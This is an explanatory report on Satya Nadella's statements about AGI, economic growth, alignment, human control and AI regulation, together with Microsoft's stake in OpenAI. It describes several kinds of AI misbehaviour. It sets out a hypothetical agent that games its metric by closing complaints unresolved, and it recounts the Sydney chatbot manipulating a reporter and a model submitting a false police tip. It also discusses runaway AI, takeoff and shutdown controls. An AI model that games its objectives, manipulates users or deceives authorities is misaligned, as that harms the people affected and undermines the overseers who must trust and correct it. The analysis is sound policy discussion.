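# Satya Nadella on AGI, AI risk and regulation

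## Nadella, Microsoft and what the company has at stake in AI

Satya Nadella is the chairman and chief executive of Microsoft, the American software and cloud computing company. He joined it in 1992, ran its server business from 2011, and became chief executive in February 2014 and chairman in June 2021, according to Microsoft's annual report to US regulators, *Form 10-K* (2026). Under him Microsoft became the main early backer of OpenAI, the laboratory behind ChatGPT, which is a large part of why people listen to his opinions on artificial intelligence. Between 2023 and the end of 2026 he spoke publicly about runaway AI, companies that announce they have reached human-level AI, and whether anyone should slow the technology down, and he changed his mind on some of these subjects.

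Nadella discusses AI in interviews, in short posts on X and LinkedIn and, since December 2025, on a personal blog, "sn scratchpad". Business Today's *From 'AI Slop' to substance* (2026) reported that the blog's first entry was "Looking Ahead to 2026". Storyboard18 covered the entry on 31 December 2025, and Windows Central noted that Nadella had shared it on LinkedIn. In it he described a "model overhang", in which AI systems gain ability faster than people can turn it into real-world results. TechSpot reported that he also wanted to move past the argument over "slop vs sophistication" and consider how people work once they have such tools. On the blog Nadella chooses the subject and wording himself rather than answering an interviewer's questions, but Business Today read the first entry as an account of Microsoft's thinking as much as his own.

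### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Definitions differ, and there is no agreed test for it. OpenAI's public definition, as paraphrased by Fortune (2025), is a system that performs most economically valuable cognitive tasks at least as well as a human. Superintelligence is AI that clearly outperforms the best humans in nearly every field. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model can lose that status within months. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare models. A high score shows that a model can do those tasks, but does not by itself show that it can do most intellectual work.

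Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers and users intend. Human control is the ability of authorised people to direct, limit and stop a system, whatever its aims. The two are easily confused. Suppose a company sets an AI agent to work through customer complaints and scores it by how many it closes. The agent learns to close the difficult ones without resolving them. Its supervisors have it under control, because they can read every action in a log, cut off its access and shut it down within a minute. But it is misaligned, because they wanted satisfied customers and it aims to close as many cases as possible. Their control protects them only while somebody notices the fault and the agent cannot get round the shutdown. A system could also faithfully pursue its users' aims but be impossible to stop if those aims turned out to be a mistake.

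### Investor, cloud seller and model developer

Microsoft held roughly 25% of OpenAI in mid-2026, counting its interest as if converted into shares. It had promised $13.0 billion in funding and paid $11.9 billion of that by 30 June, according to Microsoft. The 27% figure that also circulates dates from October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation and Fortune put the holding at about $135 billion. Money from other investors has since diluted Microsoft's share. Nadella told shareholders that month, in an earnings call that Microsoft published, that "we have roughly 10Xed our investment", which is consistent on paper with a $135 billion holding and $13 billion in promised funding. As a shareholder, Microsoft gains or loses with OpenAI's value, which a restrictive law could lower.

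OpenAI is also a customer. It rents computing power from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, and pays Microsoft a share of its revenue. Together these brought Microsoft $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026, about 7% of its total revenue of $331.8 billion. The proportion is rising. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) puts the figure for the three months to 30 September 2026 at $10 billion, or about 11%, which exceeded Microsoft's revenue that quarter from Xbox and from search and advertising.

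Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI looks greater when measured against its AI revenue than against its total cloud revenue. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, reported an analysis of the company's filings that traced around 70% of its AI revenue to OpenAI. A week earlier, on a July 2026 call with investors, chief financial officer Amy Hood said that nearly 90% of the year's $214 billion in cloud revenue came from customers other than frontier model companies (Microsoft, 2026). Both can be right, because the cloud total includes much that is not AI, such as office software and LinkedIn. Hood's figures for future business are more in line with Corden's report. Revenue that commercial customers had contracted for but Microsoft had not yet earned grew 84%, to $678 billion, but excluding OpenAI it grew 25%.

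Microsoft also sells other laboratories' models. Nadella said on the same call that its catalogue held over 11,000 models, including the latest from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and xAI, and that the number of customers building with models from several providers had grown fivefold since January. He said customers benefit because "every model is substitutable". This also benefits Microsoft, because the laboratories have to compete on price while Microsoft, which runs the platform, keeps the customer whichever model they choose. Microsoft has also invested in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, and booked a $3.2 billion gain on that investment in the quarter.

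Microsoft can withstand OpenAI losing ground to a competitor, but a general fall in demand for AI would hurt it much more. It spent $41 billion on capital projects in that quarter, and by the end of June it had signed a further $329.1 billion of leases that had not yet begun. These were mainly for data centres, and some were still subject to conditions. The effect on Microsoft of slower development of stronger models is harder to predict, because customers could keep using the models they have, while the laboratories might rent less computing power to train new ones.

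The third and newest position is Microsoft's development of its own MAI models (short for Microsoft AI), for which it has also written a code of conduct. By July 2026 they included its first reasoning model, MAI Thinking 1, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. Nadella promoted the MAI models mostly on cost. He said that in Excel, a small MAI coding model delivered quality comparable to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on the most common tasks, for significantly less money. The company's ambitions sounded larger by October, when its AI chief told staff that Microsoft had trained a model better than OpenAI's with a quarter of the computing power, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI's*. Although a claim made to staff is weak evidence of what the model can do, it is a good sign that Microsoft now regards OpenAI as a competitor. Sweezy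 (2026), in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, had described the relationship in similar terms in June.

As a developer, Microsoft would have to obey any law that binds the makers of frontier models. If its own models still trail the best, it might also benefit from a rule that slows the leading developers. These interests are evident from the company's accounts and products, but they do not establish Nadella's motives for what he says.

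### Why the word "AGI" carried contractual weight

For most of the partnership, Microsoft also had an unusual stake in how AGI was defined. OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose mission was to see that AGI benefits all of humanity. When it took Microsoft's money, from 2019 on, it licensed its technology to Microsoft to use and sell. The license excluded AGI, so that no single company would own the most powerful system OpenAI might ever build. OpenAI's board would decide when a system counted as AGI. Microsoft would then have no right to that system, but would keep its rights to earlier ones.

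Microsoft's access to the technology it was building its products on therefore depended on a term with no agreed test, and OpenAI had the power to decide when that term applied. Nadella played down the danger in public, according to Computing's *Microsoft takes 27% stake as OpenAI becomes public benefit corporation*, while industry watchers warned that the clause left Microsoft vulnerable to OpenAI's definitions. OpenAI could gain bargaining power by threatening to declare AGI, and Microsoft had good reason to want a high bar for declaring it.

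In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had set a threshold for AGI in an unpublished agreement. OpenAI would reach it once its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, the total to which its earliest investors were entitled. This differs greatly from the public definition of a system able to do most human work. Such a system might never earn that much if competitors sold something similar cheaply, and a system with one narrow but lucrative ability might earn it without being general. The threshold makes more sense as protection for investors, because OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year at the time, so Microsoft's rights would not end until well into the future.

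Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement on 28 October 2025. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 and include models developed after AGI, so a declaration no longer threatened its access to them. OpenAI announced that it would continue sharing revenue with Microsoft only until the panel verified AGI, although the payments would be spread over a longer period. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end at verification or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI also agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. Edwards (2025), in *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement*, stressed how much the companies' sharing of technology and revenue would change with the panel's decision. Early verification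 would have saved OpenAI money at Microsoft's expense, which is presumably why the companies gave the decision to an independent panel.

That version lasted six months. On 27 February 2026 the two companies were still assuring the public that "AGI definition and processes are unchanged", in a joint statement that Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, set beside what followed. OpenAI was by then looking beyond Microsoft for computing power. It planned to use large amounts of Amazon's chips, and Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in it, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm of independent analysts. On 27 April Microsoft (2026) announced an amended agreement, and OpenAI's *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership* set out the same changes. These are the latest published terms:

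- Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.
- OpenAI pays Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue as before through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".
- Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue.
- OpenAI's products reach Azure first, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support what they need. OpenAI may sell them through any other cloud as well.

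The percentage is 20, and the companies have not disclosed the cap, according to the news report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. Microsoft's announcement does not use the term AGI. Willison inferred from its wording about "technology progress" that the AGI clause was no longer in force, and both Directions on Microsoft and The Decoder, an AI news site, reached the same conclusion. They are surely right about the money and the product licence, since both now run to fixed dates whatever OpenAI builds. Their conclusion is less certain for the research methods. Microsoft mentioned neither the methods nor the expert panel in April, so a verified AGI might still end Microsoft's access to the methods early.

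The dates of Nadella's statements matter for interpreting them. When he dismissed self-declared AGI milestones in February 2025, OpenAI's board could still have ended Microsoft's rights by declaring that AGI had been reached. By the time he spoke about slowing AI down, in the autumn of 2026, Microsoft had almost no such stake in an AGI declaration.

The October 2025 agreement also left Microsoft free to pursue AGI on its own. Within weeks Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the laboratory DeepMind who runs Microsoft's AI division, was leading a new superintelligence team there. Its stated aim is "humanist superintelligence", by which Suleyman means very advanced AI that serves people and stays within set limits, often specialising in a field such as medicine, rather than a highly autonomous system with open-ended powers. Suleyman works for Nadella, but the phrase and the case for it are Suleyman's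 own and are not evidence of Nadella's views.

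## Why Nadella would measure AI by economic growth, not AGI milestones

Nadella made his best-known remark about AGI in reply to a question about revenue. In *Satya Nadella*, a February 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that Microsoft was earning $13 billion a year from AI and would reach $130 billion in about four years if the trend held. He asked what Microsoft would do with so much machine intelligence, and whether it would need AGI to earn that much.

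Nadella set the revenue aside and said that if intelligence was about to become abundant, "the first thing we have to observe is GDP growth". Rich countries were growing at about 2% a year, which he took to be roughly zero after inflation. He argued that anyone who compared AI to the Industrial Revolution ought to produce growth to match. "Us self-claiming some AGI milestone, that's just nonsensical benchmark hacking to me," he said. "Us" meant AI companies, including his own, and "benchmark hacking" seems to have meant choosing your own measure of AGI and then announcing that you have met it. He would look instead for a world economy growing at 10% a year, a proposal this report calls the growth test.

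Nadella gave more than one growth figure. The transcript has "10%, 7%, developed world, inflation-adjusted, growing at 5%", then 10% for the whole world a few sentences later. He may have meant that rich countries would grow by 7% in cash terms, or about 5% after 2% inflation, while the world as a whole reached 10%. He did not say whether the 10% included inflation. His starting point was also wrong, because the 2% growth reported for rich countries is already adjusted for inflation. The error matters mainly because it makes present growth look worse than it is, though Nadella did say that he was no economist.

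### What growth of 10% would mean

The choice of figure makes a large difference, because growth compounds.

| Growth per year | Years for the economy to double | Size after ten years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.22 |
| 5% | 14.2 | 1.63 |
| 7% | 10.2 | 1.97 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 2.59 |

Patel put the world economy at about $100 trillion. After ten years, it would produce $163 trillion a year at 5% growth and $259 trillion at 10%, two of the rates Nadella gave. The $96 trillion difference is nearly the size of today's economy.

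Britain's output grew by only 1% to 2% a year during the main decades of the Industrial Revolution, from about 1760 to 1830, so Nadella was asking for much faster growth than it produced. The countries that have sustained 10% for a decade or more, such as Japan in the 1960s and China after 1980, were largely catching up with technology that already existed elsewhere. His 10% figure makes more sense if he had a faster Industrial Revolution in mind. He hoped at the time to fit the next 250 years of progress in chemistry into 25, and the same tenfold compression would turn growth of 1% a year into roughly 10%.

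Patel objected that 10% growth "really depends on getting something like AGI working", because machines would have to do or assist an enormous amount of the work that people do now. Growth at that rate would add $10 trillion in the first year, and after five years the economy would be producing $61 trillion a year more than it does now, which is about what Patel estimated all human workers earn ($60 trillion). Nadella did not dispute this. He talked instead about how income is divided between workers and owners, and said that a democracy could not stay stable if capital earned a return and labour did not. If Patel was right, Nadella's growth test is still a test for AGI, but one that would detect it late.

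### How far the argument goes

Nadella never set out his reasoning step by step, but his answers in the interview supply an argument:

1. AGI has no agreed definition.
2. The companies that would declare it stand to gain by doing so.
3. A technology on the scale of the Industrial Revolution must show up in economic output.
4. Growth is therefore the test of AI.

AGI is vaguely defined, and a laboratory has a stake in whether it is judged to have reached it. Microsoft had a stake too, because of the AGI clause in its agreement with OpenAI. These are good reasons to distrust a laboratory's own announcement, but they are not reasons to choose economic growth as the measure instead. An exam that outsiders wrote and marked would deal with the conflict of interest just as well, and it would at least fix a definition.

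AI executives often compare AI to the Industrial Revolution, and Nadella was fair to ask them for economic growth to match. But the narrower claim that a system can do most intellectual work does not imply any particular rate of growth, so low growth would not disprove it. Such a system might be too expensive to run widely, or the law might keep it out of many jobs.

Nadella called AGI declarations empty, at least when a company makes them about its own work. He did not say that AGI will never come, though people have credited him with that claim. Near the end of the interview, Patel asked whether there would be "a thing which automates all cognitive labor". Nadella objected to the definition, because cognitive labour changes as tools change. An AI agent might sort his email, and his job would then be to review the three drafts that needed his judgement. Patel asked whether AI would ever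 do that too. "It may," Nadella said, but by then there would be some third thing for people to do. Patel replied that horses are still useful in a few places, but nobody employs millions of them any more. Nadella answered that people have valued this narrow kind of work for only about 200 years and that it is not all they can do.

Nadella doubted that human work will run out, but he largely conceded that machines could match people at the work they do today: "The knowledge work of today could probably be automated." By the ordinary definition of AGI, that comes close to saying AGI is likely.

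Even so, Patel's summary of the interview said that Nadella "doesn't believe in AGI". A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI* (2025), drew the same conclusion from a second interview that November, quoting among other things his remarks on why data centres should suit many kinds of model. This inference is shaky, because in the second interview Nadella also told Patel that Microsoft would build a "world-class superintelligence team" and do the research for the several breakthroughs still needed. Those plans do not prove that he believes in AGI either, since a company may pay for research as a hedge.

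Nadella's phrase "the real benchmark" is better understood as the claim that AI will have succeeded when economies grow faster because of it. It would be too strong to read it as meaning that an AI's abilities matter only through their economic effect, because in the same February interview he treated trust and legal liability as separate conditions for deploying AI at all.

### Cases that strain the test

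Growth is harder to manipulate than a benchmark score, because a laboratory can choose which benchmark to report or train a model on similar questions, but it cannot set a country's GDP. Growth also includes what happens outside the laboratories, and Nadella expected the big winners to be the industries that use AI rather than the technology companies. A model that does brilliantly in tests but that no hospital or factory finds useful would add very little to output, so it should score low on a measure of economic benefit.

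Economic growth is a poor measure of AI's ability. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI, Claude, after mathematicians had been trying since 1859. Nobody pays to use a published theorem, so the proof added almost nothing to GDP beyond the cost of the computing power and salaries behind it. Nadella could consistently reply that he was never trying to measure mathematical ability. But then growth can't be used to judge how capable AI has become, which is what people usually want to know when they ask about AGI.

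Harm is a more serious case. A model could help someone make a pathogen or break into a power grid long before it raised growth, and statisticians publish GDP only after the quarter has ended. Some of the damage would even count as extra output, because GDP includes spending on repairs. Low growth is therefore no evidence that a model is safe. Nadella did not claim that it was, but a government that used his test as its main gauge of AI would learn of such harm too late.

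An AI boom can also raise GDP without making workers more productive. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Jason Furman (2026) estimated that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%. The effect is small relative to the spending because most of the money goes on imports, which do not count as American output. Adding the stock market gains that came with the boom brings the total to about 0.6%, less than a third of an ordinary year's 2% growth. Furman called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". Nadella had partly foreseen the problem when he told Patel that growth "can't just be supply-side". But applying his test then requires an estimate of how much growth came from using AI, and economists will disagree about that.

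A single year of high growth proves little about AI. Rich countries grew by more than 5% after inflation in 2021 as they recovered from the pandemic, meeting the lowest of Nadella's figures without much help from AI. The test needs a minimum number of years of such growth, which he did not give.

GDP also misses some of the benefits Nadella cares about most. When Patel asked what company he would start if he left Microsoft, he named health care, education and public services, and he said that very cheap AI for health care in developing countries "would be the biggest change ever". Statisticians often value public services by what governments spend on them, so a public clinic that made better diagnoses on the same budget might add nothing to measured output, at least until its patients lived longer or worked more.

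Some measures fall between a laboratory's own benchmark and the growth of the world economy. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real projects from paid freelance work and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Anthropic (2026) reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

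This index avoids much of what Nadella disliked about AGI milestones, because the laboratories did not choose the projects and clients had already shown that the work was worth paying for. It also responds quickly, with the top score rising more than sixteenfold in just over a year. At the end of that period, Furman could still find only debatable gains in productivity. But the index doesn't measure how many firms use such agents, what supervising them costs or what the freelancers do next, and growth depends on all three. It is therefore more useful than GDP for judging what AI can do, but less useful for judging whether AI has made anybody richer.

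### From a test of AGI to a condition for the boom

Nadella's concern with growth predates the dispute about AGI. When an interviewer asked him in January 2024 whether AI would destroy jobs, he named lagging productivity growth as one of the biggest problems of developed economies, Fortune (2024) reported. He raised growth again a month after the Patel interview, at the annual meeting of the venture capital firm Madrona. According to Madrona's *AI, Ambition, and a $3 Trillion Vision*, he thinks AI's success should be measured in global economic growth.

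Nadella was more patient in November 2025, when Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him again, this time with Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis. Dylan Patel contrasted Nadella's outlook with that of the "AI bro" who believes AGI is coming. Nadella agreed that AI might be the biggest thing since the Industrial Revolution, but he called it a tool and pointed out that the Industrial Revolution took about 70 years to show up in economic growth, because firms first had to change how they worked. In the February interview, he had given the example of companies that once compiled forecasts from faxes and office memos, until spreadsheets and email replaced the whole procedure. In November he said that with AI, a transition that once took 70 or even 150 years might take 20 or 25. He likewise expected countries to gain mostly by using AI well, wherever it came from.

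This is more realistic than what he had said in February, but it weakens the growth test. Growth had gone from the first thing to look for to one of the last, since it would appear only after firms had reorganised. If growth may take 25 years to appear, slow growth in 2030 would not show that AI had fallen short of its promise, and during those years the test could not settle whether AGI had arrived.

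By July 2026 Nadella was also using growth to answer whether AI was a bubble. Fareed Zakaria asked him this on CNN, given that OpenAI had promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars while earning a fraction of that. *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he neither accepted nor rejected the word "bubble". He said that productivity "has to translate into very broad-based economic growth", and that otherwise "we're not going to have this movie end well". He had previously used growth as a standard for other people's claims about AGI, but here he treated it as what the industry, including Microsoft, needed to justify its spending. The remarks Stanciuc quoted no longer included the 10% figure.

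Stanciuc compared this with a report from the same weekend that Microsoft was so short of computing power that it was giving Copilot, its own AI assistant, priority over its cloud customers. A shortage would be surprising in a bubble that had begun to deflate, but it does not meet Nadella's condition. It shows only that customers want to buy computing power, and they might be wasting what they buy.

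Nadella had distinguished building AI from getting value out of it since at least February 2025, and on 6 December 2026 he published an essay about the distinction on his blog. *The Two Frontiers of Intelligence* (Nadella, 2026) separates the frontier of building intelligence from the frontier of building with it. He described the debate about how to pace the first as the right one to have, then devoted the essay to the second, which he also called the "cost-to-outcome frontier". "Intelligence is an input to economic growth, not a measure of it," he wrote. This is the clearest statement of the point behind his phrase "benchmark hacking", that a better model is a means to results and announcing one doesn't show that it has produced any.

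Nadella took his method from the economist George Stigler, who in 1961 asked how long a buyer should go on looking for a lower price. Suppose shops charge anything from $100 to $200 for the same camera, with every price equally likely. A buyer who visits one shop can expect to pay $150. The expected lowest price falls to about $133 with two shops, $125 with three and $120 with four. If each visit costs $6 in time, the third is worth making because it saves about $8, but the fourth is not because it saves only $5. Nadella would have firms decide "how much intelligence the task is worth" in the same way, paying for a stronger model, or for more effort from the same one, only while the improvement in the result is worth more than the extra cost.

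Nadella wrote that for many well-defined business tasks, a more capable model already brings only a small extra return. *Satya Nadella's two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs* (Constantin, 2026) led with his statement that today's models are capable enough for much everyday office work. Nadella's best example was a system that the consumer goods company Unilever built with Microsoft to process trade claims. The two companies started with a frontier model, built a benchmark, and collected claims data and records of the system's runs. They then tuned open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, until these did about as well on the benchmark at a fraction of the cost. Nadella also recommended small "decision engines", which choose from a fixed list of options in milliseconds and can pass hard cases to a larger model.

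This is somewhat ironic, since he was now advising every firm to write its own benchmark. But in 2025 he objected to judges who stand to gain from a favorable verdict, and that objection still holds. A laboratory that sets itself an easy test for AGI may gain from announcing that it passed, while a firm that writes a poor test of its own claims processing ends up paying the wrong claims.

The essay is less convincing as an account of where growth will come from. A cheaper way to process claims raises Unilever's profits, but it raises national output only if the people and money it frees produce something else. Nadella recognised that automating existing routines was just a start, and hoped that firms would redesign their work and find new sources of value. He did not estimate how much this would add. Hunt (2026), in *Microsoft's CEO thinks AI's future depends on a single outcome*, found the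 argument strong but convenient for Microsoft, which sells Copilot. It also suits the company's cloud business, which sells models from many laboratories.

Patel's objection from February 2025 applies more strongly here. Nadella told him then that AI needed to become both better and cheaper. If models are now good enough for much office work but productivity gains are still hard to find, the reason may be slow adoption, as Nadella believes, in which case growth should pick up as firms reorganise. But it may be that routine office work could never yield growth close to 10%, and that such growth depends on the more capable models that his essay treats as unnecessary for most tasks.

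## Loss of control, alignment and the extinction statement he did not sign

The more capable models that such growth may require would also be the hardest to control. In an interview that CBS Mornings published on 8 February 2023, Nadella said, "Runaway A.I., if it happens, is a real problem." Bove (2023), in *Microsoft’s CEO says A.I. could help humanity create a ‘utopia’*, explained "runaway" as AI that exceeds human intelligence and dominates its creators. Nadella's remedy, "to make sure it never runs away", is circular, but he also said that people should first use powerful models where humans are "unambiguously, unquestionably" in charge. In his example, AI drafts text and a person reads, edits and approves it.

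The rule concerns where to use AI, which Nadella wanted to settle before discussing alignment. It works well for drafts, because a person checks the result before it has any effect. It gives much less guidance on an agent that acts for hours on its own. Nadella implied that other uses would follow when he spoke of a "first set", but he did not say what would make it safe for people to give up control.

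Microsoft had unveiled a version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot that week, and Nadella was impatient to release it widely. He thought new technology could be perfected only "in the market with real human feedback". Later that month the chatbot, which called itself Sydney, tried to persuade a New York Times reporter to leave his wife. Microsoft soon restricted it, so people did have control, but the company discovered the fault only after outsiders had begun to use the product. The late discovery was tolerable because Sydney could only talk.

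### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." More than 350 people signed, according to IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023). They included the heads of the three leading laboratories, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* lists two Microsoft executives among its signatories, chief technology officer Kevin Scott and chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz. Nadella did not sign, and his reason is unknown.

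People stayed off the list for different reasons. Elon Musk had warned about AI for years, but Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) noted that his name was missing at the launch. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta and thought such fears overblown, did not sign either. Nobody at Meta signed, and CIO Dive found no signatories from Amazon, so the chief executives of at least two other large technology companies were also absent.

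A missing signature is therefore weak evidence of what someone believes. Suppose that nobody who dismissed extinction risk would have signed, and that half of the executives who took it seriously would have declined for legal or business reasons. If you initially put the chance that an executive dismissed the risk at one in three, learning that he had not signed should raise it to one in two. These figures are invented, but the true effect is unlikely to be much larger unless nearly every worried executive was willing to sign.

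The absence of Nadella's signature means slightly more than it would on a longer letter. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told Fortune that the center kept the statement short to avoid burying its main message. The statement did not call for a pause or a law, so an executive could not have declined to sign because he disliked the remedy. He could still have objected to the comparison with nuclear war, or to putting extinction ahead of nearer harms.

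Scott's and Horvitz's signatures show that Microsoft did not keep its senior staff from signing. The center advertised the support of Microsoft executives in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. But their signatures do not show what Nadella thinks. His remarks on runaway AI come closest to the subject, and in them he did not mention extinction or estimate its probability.

### Courts as a limit on powerful AI

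Nadella wrote in a 2017 book that people might be creating a new species, "one whose intelligence may have no upper limits". Patel read this to him in February 2025 and asked whether superhuman intelligence would arrive while he was chief executive. Nadella answered that trust had to come first, and that the biggest limit on powerful AI might be the law.

He argued that legal systems assume human beings who own property, have rights and answer for what they do. Even a very powerful AI works with authority delegated by a person, and nobody can deploy it unless a person accepts liability for the result. In his view, no society would let that person escape liability by blaming the AI, so nobody will deploy systems that are out of control. He said an AI "takeoff", in which systems improve faster than people can respond, might be a real problem, but before that "the real problem will be in the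 courts".

Patel objected that a takeoff could happen outside America, in a country with more permissive laws. Nadella replied that no society would be indifferent to the danger, and that the world already knows how to impose consequences on rogue states and criminals. This answer is reasonable for ordinary crime but much weaker for a takeoff, because sanctions and prosecutions come after the act, and North Korea built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

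Nadella's argument has a more basic gap even within one country. In his account, liability limits AI because customers want somebody to take responsibility for the product, but a laboratory may train a model for months, and use it in its own research, before the model has any customers. If the model does damage in that time, the victims can sue, but nobody has had to accept liability beforehand, so the check he relied on has not yet applied.

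Liability also deters poorly when the possible harm exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose a company worth $3 trillion expects to earn $10 billion from a model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $100 trillion of damage, about a year of the world's output. The expected damage is $100 billion. But the company can lose at most $3 trillion, so its own expected loss is only $3 billion, and releasing the model looks profitable. If the harm were human extinction, nobody could enforce liability at all.

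Nadella looked to technical safeguards as well as the courts. He told Patel that alignment had to "work and be verifiable in some way", that Microsoft set aside computing power for it, and that companies would have to monitor AI in use much as they monitor software for cyberattacks. Asked what assurance he would want before deploying agents in a large company, he said to be careful when AI gets a physical body and when it can act outside a closed environment. When Patel pointed out that AI was already searching the web, Nadella turned instead to controlling what it did there.

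### Why he stopped expecting alignment to come with scale

On the podcast 20VC in October 2026, host Harry Stebbings asked Nadella what he had changed his mind about in the past year, and Nadella named alignment. According to 凤凰网's *微软CEO纳德拉：以前我认为AI越强大也会越安全，现在不信了* (2026), a Chinese report of Business Insider's coverage, he had assumed that alignment would solve itself as AI became more capable. He no longer thought so, and suspected that it was a harder problem of a different kind.

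The reason he gave was that models had improved with scale as he expected, but alignment remained unsolved. He drew the same contrast in an interview with the news site Semafor published on 21 October. Quasim (2026), in *Microsoft CEO defends ‘superintelligence’ term, warns of AI security risks*, quoted him as saying that scaling laws had worked "a lot better" than he would have imagined in 2018, but that "alignment seems elusive". Scaling laws describe how models improve, fairly predictably, as developers add computing power and data. Nadella compared them to Moore's Law, the long-running trend towards more transistors on a chip. Both patterns have held up so far, but improvement in a model's abilities implies nothing about its aims.

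His old belief had some basis, because a more capable model is better at working out what its user meant, so mistakes that come from misunderstanding should become rarer. But the complaints agent described earlier closed cases without resolving them even though it had not misunderstood anybody, and a more capable version would find more ways to do this. Nadella did not offer this explanation, but it fits his suspicion that alignment is a different kind of problem.

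The change was also smaller than it may sound. He had told Patel in 2025 that parts of alignment were "real science problems", so he already knew researchers had work to do. He gave up the expectation that progress in capability would bring the solution with it. This matters a great deal for policy, because a company that held the old belief could build stronger models quickly and expect them to become safer, but on his new view each stronger model may widen the gap between what AI can do and what anyone can make it aim for. The problem may still be solvable, and Nadella told Semafor that he hoped researchers would solve it.

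By November he was describing the stakes more bluntly. *Satya Nadella at DealBook* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he said of alignment, "If it doesn't happen, we are in a world of hurt," at the New York Times' DealBook Summit on 18 November. He also said that models whose reasoning people cannot read should be banned. "A world of hurt" is strong language from the head of a company that sells AI, but it could describe anything from widespread outages to a catastrophe, so it does not show that he endorses the CAIS statement.

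At DealBook he was much more specific about misuse. He said AI models let anyone run what amounted to a persistent attacker that only states used to have, and that attackers were exploiting software flaws so quickly that companies had to install patches without time to test them. An AI that does what a criminal asks is aligned with its user, so progress on that kind of alignment would not remove this danger.

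### A condition for pursuing superintelligence

Nadella had already set a condition for building the most powerful systems. Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity* reported that he responded on X on 13 September 2026 to Amodei's call to slow AI development. IANS's *AI not worth pursuing unless it helps humanity* (2026) quoted him as writing that if AI "is not helping humanity and under human control, it's not worth pursuing". In the same post, he backed deliberate pacing so that alignment would be "right as the design goal".

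The sentence requires both conditions. A dictator's surveillance system would fail even if it were fully under human control, and a benevolent machine would fail if nobody could switch it off. This makes the sentence stricter than a promise to weigh benefits against risks, because no benefit can make up for a loss of control.

It is harder to say what would count as failing in practice. AI that helps most people may badly hurt some, and Nadella did not say how to weigh the benefits against the harms. The only measure of benefit he had proposed was economic growth, which by his own later estimate might take 20 or 25 years to appear. Control is easier to define, but his condition applies to the *pursuit* of superintelligence, so somebody has to judge whether people could control a system that does not exist yet. The burden of proof then matters, because nobody may yet be entitled to proceed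 if developers must first show that control will hold, while the condition may never stop anything if critics must show that it will fail.

Microsoft was itself pursuing superintelligence when he wrote this, though Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* describes the goal as a limited kind that keeps "humanity in control". Nadella can defend this as consistent, because he required control and thought people might achieve it by means outside the model even while alignment remained elusive. But that defence holds only if those means would work against a superintelligence, which nobody has tested.

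He also did not name anyone to decide whether a project had failed the condition, which leaves each developer to apply the principle to itself. But he wrote that a handful of entities must not control these capabilities, which suggests that he did not want the laboratories to be the only judges.

### The model as an insider

On Saturday 10 October Nadella published a long essay on X about how companies should treat the AI they deploy. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) gives the fullest account. Nadella argued that engineers can trace a fault in traditional software to particular code, but cannot trace a model's behaviour to its training data or to its weights, the numbers set during training. Because companies nevertheless give models sensitive data and let them take "mission-critical actions", he said they should think of a model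 as a possible insider risk, like an employee with access to important systems. In his view, the model need not be malicious, since any capable insider can make a mistake or fall under an attacker's influence.

Nadella wanted companies to assume from the start that a model might be compromised, and to keep authority over it separate from the supply of intelligence. He said an authorised person should always be able to pause or stop a model mid-task, which he compared to an emergency brake, and that companies should tell the people affected when a system fails. He also called for industry-wide standards where existing ones fall short, according to Free Press Journal's *Trust The Model The Least*. His essay came after Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed a series of incidents, including one in which an Anthropic model submitted a false tip in a police homicide case, according to Deccan Chronicle's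 *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026).

The comparison with employees is useful because companies have long experience of limiting what trusted people can do. But an employee works at human speed and usually fears losing a job or going to prison. A dishonest employee works at one company, while thousands of companies may be running the same faulty model.

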